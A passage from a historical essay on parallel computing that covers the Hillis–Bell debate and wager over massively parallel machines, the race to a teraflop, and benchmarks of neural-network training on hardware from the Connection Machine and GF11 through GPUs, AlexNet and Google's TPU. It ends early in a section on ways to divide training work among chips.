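Hillis also made an economic argument. A mainframe that executed 40 million instructions a second might cost $10 million, while a workstation that executed 4 million cost $100,000. The mainframe cost 100 times as much for 10 times the speed, which is why organizations were moving their work onto desktop machines. A parallel computer built from many cheap processors can grow without this loss of value for money. Hillis therefore expected most computing and data storage to return to large central machines, with desktop computers handling little more than graphics and sound. A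 bridge engineer needs to simulate an earthquake only occasionally, so a desktop machine powerful enough to do it would sit idle most of the time. Household robots could send their difficult decisions to a central machine that served hundreds of thousands of homes. Hillis gave no date for these changes, and he pointed out that mass production took more than fifty years to spread from rifles to sewing machines and bicycles.

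One of Hillis's examples was close to modern machine learning. The US Census Bureau had to use 28 million answers, written in people's own words, to assign each person to one of 232 industries and one of 504 occupations. Programmers spent 16 person-years on an expert system, a program that follows hand-written rules, and it could process about half of the forms. A second program, on a Connection Machine, compared each new answer with 100,000 answers that had already been classified. It took less than a twentieth of the programming effort and accurately classified a larger share of the forms. Hillis thought the method needed too much computation for any other kind of machine. The idea of replacing programmers' work with examples and computing power has outlasted Hillis's company. His source for the example was a technical report from that company, and his essay gives no error rates.

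Afuah and Utterback (1990), who had no machine to sell, also forecast that massively parallel machines would replace traditional supercomputers. Their paper, *The Emergence of a New Supercomputer Architecture*, applied a general theory of how industries develop, in which many firms enter with incompatible designs, one design becomes the standard, and most of the firms then leave. They counted twelve makers of massively parallel machines that had entered since 1983 and three that had left by April 1990, and took the departures as a sign that a standard design was near. But firms also leave when there are too few customers, and the count was consistent with either explanation. They favoured the hypercube as the standard design, but by 1994 Intel was using a flat grid, Thinking Machines a tree, and Cray Research a three-dimensional grid with its ends joined.

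### Bell's case for waiting

Bell agreed that large parallel machines could solve some problems very fast, but he objected to their price. In 1992 Intel was offering a special machine with about 6,000 nodes and a peak of 1.8 trillion FLOP/s for $300 million, and the largest version of Thinking Machines' CM-5 would have cost $480 million. For $30 million, the usual price of a supercomputer, a customer could get roughly 100 billion FLOP/s. Bell expected better chips to quadruple performance by 1995 and competition to halve prices, so that $30 million would buy eight times as much, or close to a trillion FLOP/s (a "teraflop"). A government that waited three years would therefore save most of the cost.

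Bell also thought that few programs could use massively parallel machines. In *Massively Parallel Computers* (October 1992), he gave personal estimates rather than measurements. He estimated that 60% of scientific programs had no useful parallelism, 20% suited shared-memory machines or vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 15% would run on clusters of workstations. He thought only 5% suited the large distributed-memory machines that Intel and Thinking Machines were selling.

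Bell and Hillis could draw opposite conclusions from how Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used its computers. The laboratory spent about three times as much on workstations as on supercomputers, but used only 15% of the workstations' capacity. By Hillis's reasoning, this waste favored sharing a central machine. Bell calculated that by 1995 the idle workstations would have about 25 times the peak power of the laboratory's central supercomputer, and wanted to connect them with fast switches. Both men wanted to use many processors at once, and much of their disagreement was about whether to design special hardware for it.

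### The race to a teraflop

Accounts of Bell's best-known forecast differ. In 1989 he predicted a teraflop computer by 1995. In 1992 he wrote that he had neglected to mention the price, but *1995 Observations on Supercomputing Alternatives* (Bell, 1996) says the 1989 forecast was for a $30 million machine by the middle of 1995. The sources also differ on whether he meant peak speed or the speed of a real program, and how accurate the forecast was depends heavily on which he meant.

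Bell forecast peak speed well. In September 1995 Sandia ordered a machine from Intel with 9,072 processors and a peak of 1.81 trillion FLOP/s. It cost $45.6 million, so $30 million would have bought about 1.2 trillion FLOP/s. The machine passed a trillion FLOP/s at the end of 1996, about a year and a half after Bell's date. In 1992 he had expected the computers inside such a machine to cost $20,000 each and reach 400 to 800 million FLOP/s. Intel put two PC processors in each computer, which together reached about 400 million FLOP/s for $10,000. The chips were slower than a simple reading of his forecast would suggest, but they were so cheap that the machine delivered nearly 40,000 FLOP/s per dollar, the top of his range.

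Real programs took longer to reach a trillion FLOP/s. In 1992 Bell expected the fastest program in his yearly prize competition to reach 100 billion FLOP/s in 1993 and most likely a trillion in 1995. The actual figures were 60 billion in 1993 and 179 billion in 1995 on a general-purpose machine, though a machine built for one kind of problem reached about 500 billion. According to *Historical Perspective and Further Reading*, part of a textbook on computer design, a prize-winning program first passed a trillion in 1999, when it simulated a shock wave at 1.18 trillion FLOP/s. It ran on an IBM machine with 5,832 processors that had cost Livermore $110 million. The textbook's 1990 estimate for reaching a trillion FLOP/s on a real program was about 5,000 processors and $100 million.

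Bell's advice to wait was sound on either measure. In May 1994 the highest speed recorded on the standard linear-equations test was 143 billion FLOP/s, on an Intel Paragon. The teraflop machines that Intel and Meiko had offered for 1993 had evidently not appeared. Bell was also right to be cautious about petaflop machines, which would be a thousand times faster. In 1992 he doubted that anyone could build one for less than $500 million by 2001. He expected a factor of 16 from better chips after 1995 and a factor of two or three from packaging and competition, but could not see where the remaining factor of 20 would come from. The first prize-winning program to run at petaflop speed came in 2009.

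### The wager

Bell also bet Hillis that in the last quarter of 1995 manufacturers would ship more computing capacity in machines with fewer than 100 data streams than in machines with more than 1,000. A data stream is roughly one processor working on its own data. The bet covered only scientific computers that cost more than $1 million. It measured capacity by the floating-point operations a machine performed in a month, not by its peak speed, so time spent broken or waiting for data lowered the total. This mattered because in 1993 Bell thought a traditional supercomputer did about as much work as a massively parallel machine with eight times its peak speed.

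Bell won the bet, which the textbook dates to 1989 and his later slides date to 1991. A 1995 survey found only six publicly known machines worldwide with more than 1,000 data streams. *IBM and Amdahl* (Miya, 1998), an FAQ for an online discussion group, cites magazine reports from January 1996 that Hillis had paid up.

Under the terms, machines with 100 to 1,000 data streams counted for neither side. According to Bell, the ten largest computing sites in the world in 1995 all had hundreds of computers working in parallel. The outcome therefore shows that thousand-processor machines had not become dominant by 1995, but not that customers had stayed with small numbers of processors.

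Two and a half years earlier, the makers had been sure that events were proving Bell wrong. *Gordon Bell Makes His Case* (McCormack, 1993), a newsletter interview, printed their replies. Hillis wrote that customers had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Connection Machines and that most had bought again. Thinking Machines, which made them, filed for bankruptcy protection the following summer. Intel's spokesman reported nearly 400 installed systems and twice as much demand in 1992 as in 1991, and suggested that Bell admit his mistake.

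### Which makers and designs would survive

In that interview Bell predicted that Fujitsu, Intel, Meiko, nCUBE and Thinking Machines, which all built distributed-memory machines, would disappear from the market. He was convinced that customers would prefer shared memory, which Kendall Square Research's machines used. He had a conflict of interest, since he consulted for Kendall Square and by 1994 sat on its board.

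Within four years all of them except Fujitsu had failed or largely given up scientific computing, but so had Kendall Square. The distributed-memory design outlived most of the companies that had sold it. Bell had been right about most of the companies, but for the wrong reason. In 1996 he conceded that his forecast of shared-memory machines had been optimistic. He now thought that separate computers joined by a switch would give the highest peak speeds for the foreseeable future, because makers could build these systems from unmodified workstations.

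He admitted other errors in the same article. Five kinds of machine were still competing, more than he had expected, and this discouraged software companies from writing for any of them. In 1992 a given peak speed had cost about ten times as much on a traditional supercomputer as on a massively parallel machine, but by 1996 he estimated that it cost only three times as much. The vector supercomputers that many academics had dismissed were still selling, and it took eight to ten of the fastest microprocessors to match the peak speed of one vector processor.

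Bell published a market outlook in June 1994. He expected IBM to become the leading supplier within a year, and advised every maker to use standard processors, networks and software instead of special ones. IBM had installed about 70 machines by the end of 1993, and in 1996 he still thought it likely to succeed, but he gave no sales figures to show whether it led. His advice about standard parts was the best forecast in the document. In 1996, a NASA project called Beowulf met its target of a billion FLOP/s for less than $50,000 with 16 ordinary PCs. Bell also predicted that virtually all computers would be scalable by 2000, meaning that customers could enlarge them by adding more of the same parts. This prediction is too vague to score because he was willing to count simple computers on a fast network as scalable.

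### The move to thousands of processors

The record of the prize helps to date the change that Hillis had predicted. Bell (2017), in *Gordon Bell Prize, Three Decades*, lists the winning machines with their degree of parallelism. These are some of the general-purpose ones:

| Year | Machine | Processors or cores |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | nCUBE at Sandia | about 1,000 |
| 1990 | Connection Machine CM-2 | 16,000 |
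| 1993 | Connection Machine CM-5 | 1,000 |
| 1995 | Fujitsu Numerical Wind Tunnel | 128 |
| 1997 | Intel machine at Sandia | 4,096 |
| 1999 | IBM Blue Pacific | 5,832 |
| 2005 | IBM BlueGene/L | 131,072 |
| 2013 | Sequoia | 1,600,000 |
| 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | 10,600,000 |

The figure for 1990 is the number of one-bit processors in the CM-2. It is not directly comparable with the later figures, which are numbers of cores, many of which fit on one chip. In 1995 and 1996 the winner was a Fujitsu machine with fewer than 200 powerful vector processors, rather than a massively parallel machine. From 1997 on, every general-purpose winner whose size Bell lists had more than a thousand processors.

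Bell remembers Hillis predicting that by 1996 most supercomputing would use more than 1,000 processors. The very largest programs reached that scale about a year later than he predicted, and the top of the Top500 list as a whole may have reached it as much as a decade late. The list, which began in 1993, ranks the world's fastest machines by how quickly they solve linear equations. In 1995 the most common type on it was a shared-memory machine whose processors all used one set of wires, a design that rarely went beyond a few dozen processors. By 2005 the 25 fastest machines were all clusters or other collections of separate computers.

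Forecasts of how much parallelism programs could use were wrong, some too high and others too low. According to Bell's slides, some researchers claimed in 1987 that parallelism would reach a factor of a million by 2002, but it didn't until 2013. Bell predicted a factor of 100 by 1997, and in 1992 he still expected 30 to 100. The winner of the 1997 Gordon Bell Prize used 4,096 processors. Bell's range better described everyday use. He noted in 1993 that Caltech's machine with about 500 nodes usually ran as four or five separate parts, none with more than 100 processors.

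Speed grew more steadily than parallelism. According to Bell, the fastest prize-winning program reached a billion FLOP/s in 1988, a trillion in 1999 and a quadrillion in 2009, so speed grew 1.9 times a year from 1988 to 1999 and 2 times a year from 1999 to 2009. In 1992 he attributed the growth up to then, about 2.15 times a year, to a factor of 1.6 from faster chips and 1.36 from more parallelism, so better chips contributed more even in the years when people talked most about massive parallelism.

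### The market that did not appear

The technical forecast came true, though somewhat late. Its supporters also predicted that many customers would pay for specially designed machines, and this commercial forecast failed. The clearest example is Kendall Square's estimate that the business market would reach about $30 billion within two or three years, equivalent to 30,000 machines at $1 million each. Thinking Machines, the leading company of 1990, sold about $65 million worth of machines that year.

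Later sales are hard to add up, because makers counted machines of very different sizes. Intel and nCUBE each had about 400 systems installed in 1993 or 1994, but most of them must have been small, given how few large ones existed in 1995. Bell wrote in 1994 that most forecasters expected the commercial market to grow rapidly and overtake the scientific one. He thought this possible if users did not have to notice that their programs were running in parallel. By March 1996 he was describing American supercomputing as "a small, vanishing market". According to the textbook, the market for the very largest machines did not grow as people had hoped in the following years, and it was too small to pay for custom hardware and software.

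Demand for central computing eventually came from the internet. Google built its search engine from clusters of desktop computers, while AltaVista, the previous leading search engine, used large shared-memory machines. By 2013 nearly all internet services ran on clusters. Much of the world's computing had moved back to central machines, as Hillis had predicted, but without the price advantage he had expected from special parallel hardware. According to the textbook, a system with 5,000 processors costs more than 5,000 times as much as a desktop computer with the same processor. Sharing computers was still economical for the reason Hillis had illustrated with his bridge engineer, and the companies that profited from it used ordinary PC parts.

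## Speed tests of neural networks on parallel hardware, 1987 to 2017

The makers of massively parallel computers mostly hoped for customers in science and business, but a few researchers also trained neural networks on the machines. These researchers published the speeds they measured in a common unit, so readers can compare the hardware of the late 1980s with the graphics cards that replaced it twenty years later.

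Nearly all of the tests used back-propagation, which is still the standard way to train a network. A program feeds a training pattern forward through the network's layers and compares the output with the correct answer. It then passes the error backward to work out how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts each connection's weight slightly. The weights make up most of a network's parameters.

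The tests measured speed in connection updates per second, the number of connections in the network multiplied by the number of training patterns processed each second. The usual test was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. It had 203 input units, 60 hidden units, 26 output units and 13,826 connections. A machine that processed 1,000 patterns a second therefore scored 13.8 million.

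A connection update takes up to six floating-point operations, the same factor as in the modern estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. Connections from the input layer take only four, because the error does not have to be propagated back to the inputs. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) calculated an average of 4.23 operations per connection update for NETtalk in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*.

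### The Connection Machine, Warp and GF11

Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg ran back-propagation on the CM-1, the first Connection Machine, and described the work in *Network learning on the connection machine* (1987). They assigned each weight its own processor. NETtalk had too few weights to occupy more than about 16,000 of the 65,536 processors, and it ran at 2.6 million updates a second. With a larger network, a full machine could reach 13 million, nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2 supercomputer. Communication between the processors limited the program's speed more than arithmetic did.

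Carnegie Mellon's Warp, a machine with ten processors, soon beat it. Warp cost about $350,000 and had a peak speed of 100 million FLOP/s. In *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988) first divided the network, so that each processor simulated a tenth of the units in every layer. They then divided the training data instead. Nine processors worked on ten patterns each while the weights streamed in from a larger memory, and the tenth processor collected the weight changes. Each time a processor received a weight, it could use it ten times, so memory no longer limited the speed.

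Warp reached 17 million updates a second. It finished the NETtalk task in under a minute, while the CM-1 took about eight minutes. The group also used Warp to train a network that steered a van from camera and laser images. That network had about 105,000 connections, and training it with 40 passes through some 50,000 simulated road images took three and a half hours.

In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2* (1990), Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues at Thinking Machines gave each processor one unit from every layer and the weights leading into it. The processors repeatedly multiplied, added the result to a running total and passed a value to their neighbour. The speed usually quoted for this program, 40 million updates a second, is an extrapolation for a full machine; the group measured 2.5 million on 4,096 processors and multiplied by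 16. A full machine would have held 1,024 copies of the network, each needing its own training pattern, but the example had only 64 patterns.

Other programmers soon ran neural networks much faster on the same computer, so a single published speed is a poor guide to what a machine could do. Code from Los Alamos, described in *Efficiently modeling neural networks on massively parallel computers*, processed 1.3 billion connections a second on a full CM-2. The number of operations per connection suggests this was the forward pass alone, for which Zhang and colleagues had claimed 180 million. For training with a related program, Witbrock and Zagha estimated 400 to 650 million updates a second, at least ten times the 1990 figure.

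Witbrock and Zagha used GF11, the fastest of the general-purpose machines. It was an experimental SIMD computer at IBM with 566 processors, of which 356 worked properly in August 1989. It trained NETtalk at 901 million updates a second, equivalent to 3.8 billion FLOP/s. That was 54% of the working processors' peak speed, three times the utilization that Reflection AI reported for its language model in 2026.

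Like Warp, GF11 divided the data, and the processors had to add up their proposed changes before they could alter the weights. When they passed the changes around a ring, one processor at a time, the speed rose to 222 million updates a second with 128 processors and then fell to 84 million with 512. When they added the changes in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, 512 processors needed only nine steps, and the speed rose to 1.2 billion. (The timings for 512 are real, but the faulty processors made the answers wrong.)

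Much of GF11's speed came from changing the weights only once per pass through all 12,022 patterns. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that it would slow to about 180 million connection updates per second if it changed them every 512 patterns. A program that changes the weights after every pattern can learn NETtalk in ten passes, but GF11 would make only ten changes in that many passes, which would hardly be enough. Witbrock and Zagha conceded that GF11 might take longer to learn the task than a machine with a much lower score. Connection updates per second measure how fast a machine processes patterns, not how much it learns from them, which depends partly on the batch size.

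| Machine | Processors | Million updates per second | Patterns between weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-1 | about 16,000 | 2.6 | not given |
| Warp | 10 | 17 | 90 |
| CM-2 (extrapolated) | 65,536 | 40 | 1,024 |
| Ring Array Processor | up to 40 | 106 | 1 |
| GF11 | 356 | 901 | 12,022 |
| CNAPS, eight chips (simulated) | 512 | 2,379 | 1 |

### Hardware built for neural networks

The Ring Array Processor and CNAPS were designed specifically for neural networks. The International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley built the Ring Array Processor for its research on speech recognition. Each board had four Texas Instruments signal-processing chips, and a ring connected all the chips. In *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor*, Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues reported up to 106 million updates a second while changing the weights after every example. Changing the weights this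 often greatly shortened training on the large, repetitive speech data. They estimated that some of their studies would have taken a workstation more than a century. Their library hid the division of work among the chips, so researchers could write programs as if for an ordinary computer.

Adaptive Solutions, a company in Oregon, made the CNAPS chip, which had 64 simple SIMD processors, each with 4,096 bytes of memory. The designers saved space by storing the weights as 16-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, after tests suggested that this was accurate enough for training. They also made 80 processors on each chip and switched off the faulty ones, which lowered the cost, according to slides from Adaptive Solutions.

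In *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip*, McCartor put the speed of eight chips at 2.38 billion updates a second. He worked for Adaptive Solutions and took the timings from a simulator. His example network also suited the hardware unusually well, because its 500 hidden units and 12 output units matched the 512 processors one to one, and its weights filled more than 90% of their memory. When the product launched, Tech Monitor reported the company's claim that a CNAPS server could train NETtalk in six seconds, compared with more than four hours on a workstation.

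None of this hardware found a large market. One reason was that neural networks were only part of what users wanted to compute. When a group at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to build a neural-network supercomputer in 1992, it first examined a speech recognizer. The recognizer spent a significant share of its time preparing the sound and searching for likely words, and special hardware would not speed up either task. The group called this "Amdahl's Law for Neurocomputing" in its final report, *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997). If the network accounted for 80% of the running time, for instance, even an infinitely fast neural chip would make the whole program only five times faster.

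The group therefore designed a more general processor with a few extra instructions for neural networks. It built more than 50 systems and gave them to researchers. A version with four processors passed a billion updates a second on a network of 5 million weights. By the group's account, the systems greatly increased its productivity, and several speech-recognition companies adopted its methods. This is good evidence that large networks were useful in the 1990s, but the companies adopted the algorithms, which could run on ordinary computers.

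Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), researchers at Microsoft and Stanford, later gave a harsher explanation in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*. They wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster" because it was expensive, unreliable and obsolete within a few years. It also had few libraries, and researchers could not share their programs with anyone who lacked the same machine. One of the three had been through several such failures. If microprocessors improved 1.6-fold a year, as Bell expected, a special chip that started out ten times faster would lose its lead in about five years unless its maker could afford a new design.

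Interest in large networks was also limited, and researchers who were giving up back-propagation had little use for a chip designed to run it. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues recalled that work on digit recognition had shifted towards other methods, notably support vector machines, which draw a boundary between classes of examples.

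### Graphics cards and CUDA

Computer games created a much larger market for parallel chips. A graphics processor, or GPU, draws a scene by computing the colours of many pixels, and it can work on each one separately. A single pixel can take longer as long as the whole picture is ready in time, so a GPU can set aside a pixel that is waiting for data from memory and work on another. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has to finish a single task quickly, so its designers use much of the chip to predict the next instruction and keep recent data nearby. A GPU's designers can use that space for arithmetic.

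In matrix multiplication, as in drawing pixels, a chip can compute each number in the result separately. Matrix multiplication also needs little data for the amount of arithmetic. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations on 2 million numbers, so a chip can load a block of numbers once and use each many times. Steinkraus and colleagues considered several other machine learning methods, including support vector machines and decision trees, and ruled them out for GPUs because those methods accessed memory too often.

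Multiplying matrices on a graphics card was awkward in 2005 because the programmer had to present the calculation as a drawing. The matrices became surface textures, and a small program computed the "colour" of every pixel in a triangle. Pixels could not exchange data, so even adding up a row of numbers took several rounds of drawing. Training a network with one hidden layer required about twenty of these small programs.

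Steinkraus and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra graphics card was 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's mathematical library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the card's advantage to a factor of about 1.5. With 200 hidden units, the card was slower than the Pentium using the library. A card from ATI was seven times as fast as the basic program, but its 24-bit arithmetic was so imprecise that it doubled the error rate. The researchers were still optimistic about graphics cards, because high-end models cost only $200 to $500, the latest generation was twice as fast as the one before, and old programs would run on new cards.

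In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write for its GPUs in a language similar to C. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, explained that the programmer divides a job into blocks, and each block into threads. The threads in a block run on the same part of the chip, where they share 16 kilobytes of very fast memory and can wait for each other. They can therefore add up a row of numbers together, without the programmer having to express the sum as a graphics operation. Programmers could also call ready-made routines for matrix arithmetic. They still had to limit the traffic between the card and the computer's main memory, so Raina and colleagues kept all the parameters on the card and sent over the training examples in large groups.

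"Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors" (2009) compared a GeForce GTX 280 graphics card, which had 240 arithmetic units, with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU running a highly tuned library. Both trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The card was 12.9 times as fast as the CPU for a layer with about 590,000 weights, and 72.6 times as fast for one with 45 million. Training the largest layer on a million examples took 29 minutes on the card and about a day and a half on the CPU. The card could train a four-layer network with nearly 100 million parameters in about a day, at a time when most published networks of this type had fewer than 4 million.

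In tests by Raina and colleagues, the GPU's speedup over the CPU rose from 16 to 68 between the second and third of four layers. This seems to be mainly because the CPU program became very inefficient. The number of weights grew 8.8-fold and the GPU's running time 7.5-fold, but the CPU's running time grew 31-fold, perhaps because the data no longer fitted into its fast memory. Raina and colleagues instead attributed the larger gains to the GPU's efficiency with big matrices.

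Cireşan and colleagues returned to MNIST with the same model of card, training networks with 1.3 to 12.1 million weights and up to nine hidden layers. They slightly distorted the images before every pass so that the same image hardly ever appeared twice. The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with the previous record of 0.39%. Training it took 114.5 hours. The card ran back-propagation 40 times as fast as a Core 2 Quad processor, on which the same training would have taken about six months. The method was decades old, and Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

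The card reached 5 billion weight updates a second, more than five times GF11's score, while changing the weights after every image. The group's next paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), gives 7.5 billion. Warp had delivered about 49 updates a second per dollar in 1988. If the 2010 computer and its card cost $1,500, they delivered about 3.3 million. That is a 1.7-fold improvement each year for 22 years, close to the rate Bell had expected of ordinary microprocessors. Graphics cards could be useful without beating the general trend in chips. Gamers paid for a new generation every year or two, which no maker of neural hardware could match.

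### Intel's test of the hundredfold claims

By 2010 many researchers had reported that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs. Bremer, Johnson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for instance, listed speedups of 200 times for convolution, an image-filtering operation, and 24 times for support vector machines in *Application Kernels on Graphics Processing Units* (2005). Lee, Kim and colleagues checked such claims in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), using 14 short programs that included matrix multiplication, convolution, sorting and searching. They tuned every program for both a GTX 280 GPU and a four-core Intel Core i7-960 CPU. On average the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast. It did best at detecting collisions between objects, where it was 14 times as fast, according to HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010).

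All of the researchers worked for Intel, which made the CPU. According to DV Hardware's *Intel*, Nvidia objected that the GTX 280 was a previous-generation card and that Intel had probably run the GPU programs without optimizing them. The objection about the card is fair, but the one about optimization is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Lee and colleagues describe tuning for both chips and state that their results matched or beat the best published ones. Nvidia's spokesman Andy Keane also complained that it was unclear which programs Intel had run, although the paper names all 14. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel*, he argued more convincingly that developers cannot easily get such performance from multi-core CPUs.

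The chips' specifications provide a check that doesn't depend on either company's programming. The GTX 280's 240 units ran at 1.3 GHz, so if each did one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the card's peak was about 620 billion FLOP/s. Each CPU core could do four multiplications and four additions per cycle.

| Test | CPU | GPU's advantage in peak FLOP/s | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
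| Raina and colleagues, smallest layer | 2 cores, 3.16 GHz | 12 | 12.9 |
| Raina and colleagues, largest layer | 2 cores, 3.16 GHz | 12 | 72.6 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | 4 cores, 2.66 GHz | 7 | 40 |
| Lee and colleagues, average | 4 cores, 3.2 GHz | 6 | 2.5 |

A speedup far above the ratio of peak arithmetic speeds must come from something other than arithmetic, possibly faster memory. Cireşan and colleagues changed the weights after every image, so the graphics card had to read each weight at least twice and write it once per image. At 5 billion weight updates a second, this comes to 60 gigabytes a second, out of the roughly 100 that the card's memory could supply. Graphics cards had several times the memory speed of CPUs, but that alone does not explain a factor of 40. Much of the rest probably came from CPU code that left cores or arithmetic units idle. Cireşan and colleagues said that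 spreading the work over several cores was not easy, and they did not describe a tuned CPU version.

Timing errors can also make a GPU seem faster than it is. Raina and colleagues stated that the card took 20 milliseconds to multiply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, and that only 0.5% of this time was computation. That would require 20 trillion operations a second, about 30 times the card's peak. They may have stopped the clock after the computer sent the command but before the card finished calculating. The running times in their main comparison include everything, so they do not have this problem.

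Lee and colleagues' result makes it doubtful that GPUs were ever a hundred times faster than CPUs for neural networks. An advantage of 2 to 15 times for well-written programs, depending on the program and the CPU, fits the evidence better. But most researchers did not have Intel's engineers to help them, and compared a GPU program they could write with the CPU program they already had. For them a 40-fold speedup was real, even if the hardware did not account for all of it.

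### AlexNet and Google's 16,000 cores

The best-known demonstration of GPUs for neural networks measured accuracy rather than speed. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now known as AlexNet in a yearly competition to recognize objects in photographs. The correct label was not among its top five for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images.

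Krizhevsky trained AlexNet for five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he put half of it on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Pomerleau and colleagues had also divided the network among processors in their first attempt on Warp. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published no CPU timings. The 2012 ImageNet competition gave other researchers a reason to buy GPUs that tables of speedups had not, because the cards had helped AlexNet win by a wide margin on a problem many of them were working on.

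In the same year, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google took a very different approach. They trained a network with about a billion connections on 10 million images from online videos, using 1,000 ordinary servers with a total of 16,000 processor cores for three days. They split each copy of the network among many machines. Several copies learned from different data and sent their changes to a shared store of parameters without waiting for each other, so a slow machine did not hold up the rest. Although the images had no labels, one unit in the network learned to respond to human faces and another to cats. Educating Silicon's blog post *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* credited the improvement over earlier results simply to more computation.

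In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates and colleagues (2013) distinguished "scaling out", which spreads training across many machines, from "scaling up", which uses GPUs. They combined the two by linking four-GPU servers with InfiniBand, a fast network used in scientific computing. Three servers, with 12 GPUs in total, could train a network of a billion parameters in a couple of days, and 16 servers could train one with 11 billion.

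That is one GPU for about every 1,300 of Google's cores, a far larger ratio than the chips can explain. A GTX 280 was worth about 10 CPU cores by Lee and colleagues' average, and about 24 by peak speed. Even if the cards of 2013 were five times as fast, each would replace only 50 to 120 cores. The remaining factor of ten or more must have come from other differences. Google's servers communicated over slower links, and much of their capacity was probably wasted. The two groups also did not train the same network on the same data to the same accuracy, so the comparison shows only that a small laboratory without a data center could now train networks of that size.

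### Chips for matrix multiplication

In 2013 Google calculated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition by neural networks would require twice the computing capacity of its data centers. So it designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and began using it in 2015. Norman Jouppi and colleagues described the chip in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017).

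The first TPU could run neural networks but not train them. Its core was a grid of 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers. Data passed from one multiplier to the next, so the chip did not have to fetch them from memory for each operation. Warp had passed data down a line of processors in a similar way, and CNAPS had also saved space by using short whole numbers. Each of the TPU's multipliers could do one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 700 MHz, which gave the chip a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second.

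Jouppi and colleagues tested Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) on six programs that represented 95% of the company's use of neural networks in its data centers. On average, the TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as a server CPU or GPU of the same period. Part of the reason was that users needed quick answers. One program had to respond within 7 milliseconds, which limited how many requests a chip could process together. Under this time limit, the GPU reached 37% of its highest speed and the TPU reached 80%.

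The TPU's measured lead also depended on how the CPU was programmed. The CPU ran the networks in floating-point arithmetic, and the one program that the researchers rewrote for 8-bit numbers became about 3.5 times faster. If the others had gained as much, the researchers estimated, the TPU's lead over the CPU in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. That is still large enough to justify a special chip for a company with Google's workload. Google also built the chip for its own use, so it did not have to persuade customers to rewrite their programs for an unfamiliar machine.

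In 2017 Google announced a second TPU that could also train networks, and Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs. Each of the 640 "tensor cores" in Nvidia's V100 chip multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added the result to a third in a single step. The inputs were 16-bit numbers, but the chip could keep the sums in 32 bits, which avoided the loss of precision that had spoiled training on the ATI card in 2005. The tensor cores gave the V100 a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, about six times the 16-bit peak of its predecessor. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 was only about 1.5 times as fast as that chip.

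## Experiments on how many chips one training run can use

Laboratories divide each large training run among many chips because a single chip would take far too long. In tests on GF11 in 1989, messages between processors were slow, and the network's weights were updated too rarely for it to learn much. Better links speed up the messages, but how much data a network can usefully process between updates depends on how it learns. Since 2017, researchers have measured this amount by training the same model many times with different batch sizes, meaning different amounts of data per update.

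### Four ways to divide the work

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies matrices of parameters by a matrix of data with one column for each token. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) identifies four ways to divide this work. Two split a single multiplication across chips, and the other two give different multiplications to different chips.

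Data parallelism, the method used on GF11, splits each batch of examples among the chips. Every chip has a copy of the whole model and computes a gradient from its share of the examples. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter that indicates in which direction and how strongly to change it. The chips add up their gradients once per step, meaning one update of the parameters, and then all make the same change.

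Tensor parallelism splits each layer's parameter matrices among a group of chips. All the chips process the same tokens, but each computes only part of the layer's result. They have to combine these parts in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. This requires heavy communication, so tensor parallelism works best among chips with very fast links. Krizhevsky's division of AlexNet between two GPUs was a simple version. The training run for Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters, used groups of eight GPUs.

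Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a different set of layers. The chips pass on only each token's activations, the numbers that come out of one layer and go into the next, so there is little traffic. But the later stages have nothing to do until the first tokens arrive. Engineers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces and send them through one after another. With p stages and m pieces, the share of time a chip spends idle is

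idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

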